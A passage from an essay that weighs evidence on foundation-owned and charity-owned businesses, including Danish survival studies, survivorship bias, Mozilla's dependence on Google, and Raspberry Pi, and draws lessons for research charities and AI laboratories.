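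The researchers drew survival curves with the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates what share of the firms that reach each age exit before the next. It then multiplies the yearly chances of survival together. If 5% of firms exit in their first year and 10% of the rest in their second, the chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Because each year's estimate can come from different firms, ten years of data on firms of many ages can produce a curve that covers several decades.

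| | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exit rate, apparently per year | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Firms alive at age 30 that were gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Share of assets paid for with owners' money | 52% | 42% |

Foundation-owned firms do much better at both ages, but the figures suggest that more than half still exit in their first three decades. If 70% of the firms operating at age 30 were still there at 60, and no more than 30% of all foundation-owned firms lasted that long, then at most 43% can have reached 30 (0.30/0.70). Some of the early exits may be foundations simplifying their groups by merging one subsidiary into another.

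Thomsen and colleagues also ran regressions that allowed for size, profit, industry and year. The odds of exit were about 36% lower for foundation-owned firms than for other firms, and about 58% lower among large firms. Compared with family firms, the odds were an estimated 29% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from about 55% lower to 14% higher. Family ownership may therefore keep a company alive about as well as foundation ownership does.

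The study gives some idea of why these firms last. They borrow less than other firms, which helps them through a bad year. The largest owner's stake also changed less from year to year than at other firms, including family firms, which is modest evidence that control is more stable. Managers left less often overall, but they left more often after losses than managers at other firms did, so the foundations were evidently responding to poor results.

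The results on investment are weaker. On an index that covered research spending, equipment and the life of a firm's assets, foundation-owned firms scored no higher than family firms and slightly lower than other large firms. The data on research spending were poor, so this doesn't prove that foundations neglect it, but the study gives research charities little encouragement on that point.

### The firms that failed too early to count

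The main flaw in the survival curves is that a founder usually gives a firm to a foundation after it has succeeded. Thomsen and colleagues say a typical entrepreneur might do this some 30 years after starting the company. A firm that goes bankrupt in year five, before any such transfer, is counted among the firms not owned by foundations.

Suppose 100 identical firms start in the same year, and ownership has no effect on survival. Half of the founders plan to give their firm to a foundation when it turns 30. In each half, 30 firms fail before age 30 and another 10 before age 60.

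| | Counted as foundation-owned | Counted as other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the records | 20 | 80 |
| Failed before age 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Failed between 30 and 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Alive at 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Survival to 60, counting every firm | 50% | 12.5% |
| Survival to 60, counting only firms that reached 30 | 50% | 50% |

Comparing firms only from age 30 excludes the early failures in both groups. Including those failures would lead to the mistaken conclusion that foundations make companies four times as likely to reach 60.

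In the real data, the gap remained among firms that had reached age 30, so earlier failures can't explain it. Of these firms, 70% of those owned by foundations reached 60, compared with only 20% of the others. But some founders transfer their firms later, perhaps by leaving a 45-year-old firm to a foundation in their will. A firm that failed at 40, while its founder was still planning the transfer, counts among the others. Founders may also give their soundest firms to foundations and sell the doubtful ones.

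The survival curves also don't adjust for size, and a firm with 817 employees is generally less likely to fail than one with 38. They compare foundation-owned firms with all other firms together, although foundation-owned firms had no clear advantage over family firms in the regressions. A better test would pair firms of the same age, size and industry on the day a foundation took ownership of one of them, and follow both from then on.

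Foundation ownership probably helps an established company last, because it tends to come with low debt and an owner that rarely sells. The size of the benefit is unknown, and the 30% and 10% figures greatly overstate what a founder could gain by choosing foundation ownership at the start.

### Profits at listed companies

A firm might survive for decades because its owner tolerates poor results. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, looked for signs of this in a sample of listed firms that they describe as spanning over 40 countries. They found 237 with a controlling foundation, defined as the largest owner with at least 20% of the votes. After dropping banks, utilities and firms with missing data, they matched the remaining 97 with family-owned and investor-owned firms of similar size in the same industry. This gave them 296 firms and data from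 2001 to 2020.

The foundation-owned firms earned 12.1% a year on their assets before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 10% for the others. The gap was about 2.8 percentage points after adjusting for things like debt, age and growth. Investors also valued the foundation-owned firms more highly, with their shares and debt together worth 1.63 times the assets in their accounts, compared with 1.32 times for the others.

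There is little sign here that foundations let listed companies deteriorate. It is harder to show that foundations made the companies more profitable, because founders may have given away businesses that were already better. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder can foresee profits that far ahead. They add that firms whose founders handed them over more than 45 years ago did particularly well.

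That reply has the same weakness as the survival curves. A company that a foundation received in 1960 and ran badly would probably not still be listed and foundation-owned in 2001, so the older companies in the sample are the ones that did well. Among firms handed over within the last 45 years, which are the better comparison for anyone setting up a hybrid now, the advantage in profitability was not statistically significant.

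Schröder and Thomsen also compared listed foundation-owned firms with unlisted ones of similar size and industry. The listed firms' return on assets was about 3.4 percentage points lower, and they added less to their buildings and equipment each year, by about 3% of total assets. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that outside shareholders who want quick earnings may weaken a foundation's long-term commitment.

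This is a reasonable worry for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the evidence for it is thin. A company may list *because* its profits are too low to pay for its plans. Spending on buildings and equipment also excludes most of what a laboratory spends on research. An earlier study of Danish and Swedish companies, which Thomsen describes in his review, points the other way, since unlisted foundation-owned firms did worse than matched listed companies, while listed foundation-owned firms did better.

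### Who paid, and what nobody measured

Foundations that own companies have paid for much of this research. The Center for Corporate Governance at Copenhagen Business School lists nine that gave a total of 8.4 million kroner to its project on industrial foundations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gave the most, 2 million kroner. The project ran from 2011 to 2018, according to the centre's page on *The Industrial Foundation Project*. Three of the survival study's four researchers belonged to the centre, though the study's acknowledgements list no funder. The 2025 paper's acknowledgements include many of the same foundations.

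The centre says that sponsors have no influence over how the research is designed or published, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. Several findings are unflattering, such as the weak results on investment. Still, both papers end by recommending that policymakers give foundation ownership a fairer chance, which their funders would presumably welcome. It would help if researchers with other funding repeated the work.

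Neither study measures whether a company kept to its mission. The 2025 paper comes closest by finding that foundation-owned firms are more likely to state a purpose beyond profit, but a firm can publish such a statement without acting on it. Copenhagen Business School's *Research: Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* describes a separate study by Schröder and Thomsen in which foundation-owned firms had higher environmental and social scores than comparable firms. Those scores are better evidence of good behaviour, but a drug company can cut its emissions and treat its staff well while dropping unprofitable research into a disease.

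The evidence that the foundations themselves do charitable work is firmer. In 2019 Danish industrial foundations gave more than 12.6 billion kroner to public causes, over half of it to scientific research, according to PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations*. This is the most encouraging Danish figure for a charity that wants a company mainly as a source of money.

The record of companies that charities own for income is less relevant to a charity that wants its company to carry out the mission. *The anatomy of nonprofit control of business enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2025) treats the two kinds of business separately. At OpenAI or Elicit, a steady flow of dividends would be poor evidence of success.

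### Most charity businesses make little money

Research charities that start a business from nothing have more in common with the American nonprofits in *Should nonprofits seek profits?* (Foster and Bradach, 2005), a *Harvard Business Review* article. Foster and Bradach found that 71% of the ventures whose managers they asked had failed to make a profit. Half of the organisations that did report a profit had not fully counted indirect costs, so only about 15% had clearly made money.

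Indirect costs are easy to miss. A charity's training business might report a profit of $20,000 while using an office and a finance manager that cost the charity $30,000. Donors are then subsidising a business that was meant to reduce the charity's reliance on them. Such a business can survive for years, which is another reason not to treat survival as strong evidence of success.

The figures are more than 20 years old, and some of the ventures had little to do with research. One of the article's examples is a children's choir selling singing telegrams. A laboratory with software that customers already want should have better odds. But Foster and Bradach also found that nonprofits were often too optimistic about their business ideas, and researchers who love their own software can make the same mistake. Before starting a business, a charity should have an outsider check the sales forecast,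 and should write down how much it is willing to lose before it closes the business.

### Mozilla's dependence on Google

The Mozilla Foundation has owned the company behind the Firefox browser since 2005, and by most financial measures Mozilla has done very well. In 2014 the group received $323.3 million in royalties, mainly from search engines, and had net assets of $266.5 million, according to *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014*. In 2022 royalties were $510.4 million and net assets were about $1.2 billion, according to the foundation's later accounts. Mozilla now reports reserves of about $1.4 billion, no debt, and roughly 200 million people using Firefox each month.

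Most of Mozilla's money comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Mozilla says it was created to challenge a technology monopoly, but it depends on Google, which a US court has found to be a monopolist. In 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default in the United States, but it went back to Google three years later.

Those payments are now at risk through no fault of Mozilla's. *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in August that the US Justice Department had asked an appeals court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine, which the trial judge had refused to do. Mozilla warned that it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (MediaPost, 2026). A browser engine is the program that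 turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen, and Mozilla's is one of the few that Google and Apple don't control.

Mozilla was arguing for its own income, so the warning may be overstated. It plans to spend about $650 million in 2026. If it could spend all of its reserves, they would last a little over two years at that rate with no income. That is long enough to cut costs and look for other customers, and far longer than MPower had when its lenders arrived. Mozilla also says it wants more varied sources of revenue, though it has had a long time to find them.

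The Foundation has kept legal control throughout, and Google has no seat on its board. It is harder to say whether Mozilla passes the mission test. It has kept an independent browser going for two decades, which was much of its mission, but for most of that time Google has been the browser's default search engine, and Mozilla can't easily afford to change that.

### Raspberry Pi and Wikimedia Enterprise

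The Raspberry Pi Foundation is a British charity, set up in 2008, that promotes computing education. Its company makes small, cheap computers. They were meant for young people learning to program, but also turned out to be very useful to industry. In June 2024 the company listed its shares in London at a valuation of about £540 million. The Foundation sold some of its shares but remained the largest shareholder.

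The listing gave the Raspberry Pi Foundation money that doesn't depend on next year's computer sales. It also weakened the Foundation's control, which comes from its ordinary shares, because the Foundation loses a vote with each share it sells. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board.

Before its listing, Raspberry Pi faced some conflict between its business and its educational mission. During the chip shortage that began in 2021, it could not make enough computers and gave priority to businesses that needed them for their own products, so hobbyists and learners often had to wait. An ordinary company would probably have done the same. The choice was still defensible, because some of those businesses might have closed without supplies, and a company that loses its industrial customers has less to give to education.

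Wikimedia Enterprise is a much smaller venture. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, launched it in 2021 to sell fast, reliable feeds of Wikipedia's content to companies that use it heavily. Google was an early customer. The content remains free to everyone, so customers pay for the service. The Foundation owns the business outright and gets most of its money from donations.

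That makes Wikimedia Enterprise easier to control than any of the other businesses here. If a customer demanded something that would harm Wikipedia, the Foundation could refuse and still pay its staff. The arrangement will become less safe if AI products answer people's questions with Wikipedia's content and fewer readers visit the site and see its appeals for money. Donations could then fall while income from AI companies rises, and the Foundation could end up with Mozilla's problem. It could guard against this by limiting the share of its budget that comes from any one customer.

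### Why a young laboratory is different

The table applies the three tests of stability to each case.

| Case | Survival | Control | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish foundation-owned firms | Good, especially after age 30 | Good: owners' stakes change little | Not measured |
| Listed foundation-owned firms | Good, but the sample favours survivors | Good: stakes held for 44 years on average | Not measured, beyond purpose statements |
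| American charity ventures | Uncertain: most made no profit | Not measured | Not measured |
| Mozilla | Good so far, but threatened by the Google case | Good in law, limited by dependence on one customer | Mixed |
| Raspberry Pi | Good | Weaker since the listing | Mixed |
| Wikimedia Enterprise | Too young to judge | Good | Good so far, with no known hard case |

Mature, profitable companies score best for survival and control, and their profits explain much of that result. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership doesn't suit every company, because the firm must fund much of its growth from its own cash.

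Suppose a brewery has $1 billion of assets and earns 12% on them, like the average foundation-owned firm in the 2025 study. That gives it $120 million a year, before tax and repairs, to spend on expansion. Growing by 5% a year would take $50 million, which it could pay from its earnings without raising money from investors.

A laboratory with the same assets and earnings wants to double in size because its rivals are doing so. It needs $1 billion and has $120 million, so it must raise $880 million from investors. If they value the company at $2 billion before investing, they will receive 30.6% of it (880/2,880). After three years of raising money on these terms, a charity that originally owned the whole company would own about a third. Many young laboratories make losses, which would shrink the charity's share faster.

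Special shares can preserve the charity's votes while its stake shrinks. Danish foundations used to rely on them, but Thomsen reports that big institutional investors there began refusing new issues of shares with few votes. AI companies have had less trouble so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised tens of billions of dollars while holders of special shares had the right to appoint most or all of their directors. Investors may be less willing to accept such terms when AI is less fashionable, so a charity that expects to need special shares should create them before then.

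Thomsen notes that foundation-owned companies tend to grow more slowly than other listed companies and to have steadier earnings. Slow growth is also riskier for a laboratory that trains the largest AI models than for a brewery, which can grow slowly for a century. The laboratory may fall behind within a year, and then lose its researchers as well as its customers.

Some research charities can choose to be more like the brewery. An institute that tests AI models might earn $3 million a year from its customers, spend $2.5 million and save the rest. After five years it would have $2.5 million in reserve, enough to cover a year's costs, and no investors. It would have to turn down some work for lack of staff, and a competitor with venture capital might become much larger. A laboratory that wants to train the largest models doesn't have this option, so the long lives of Danish manufacturers are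 a poor guide to how long it will last.
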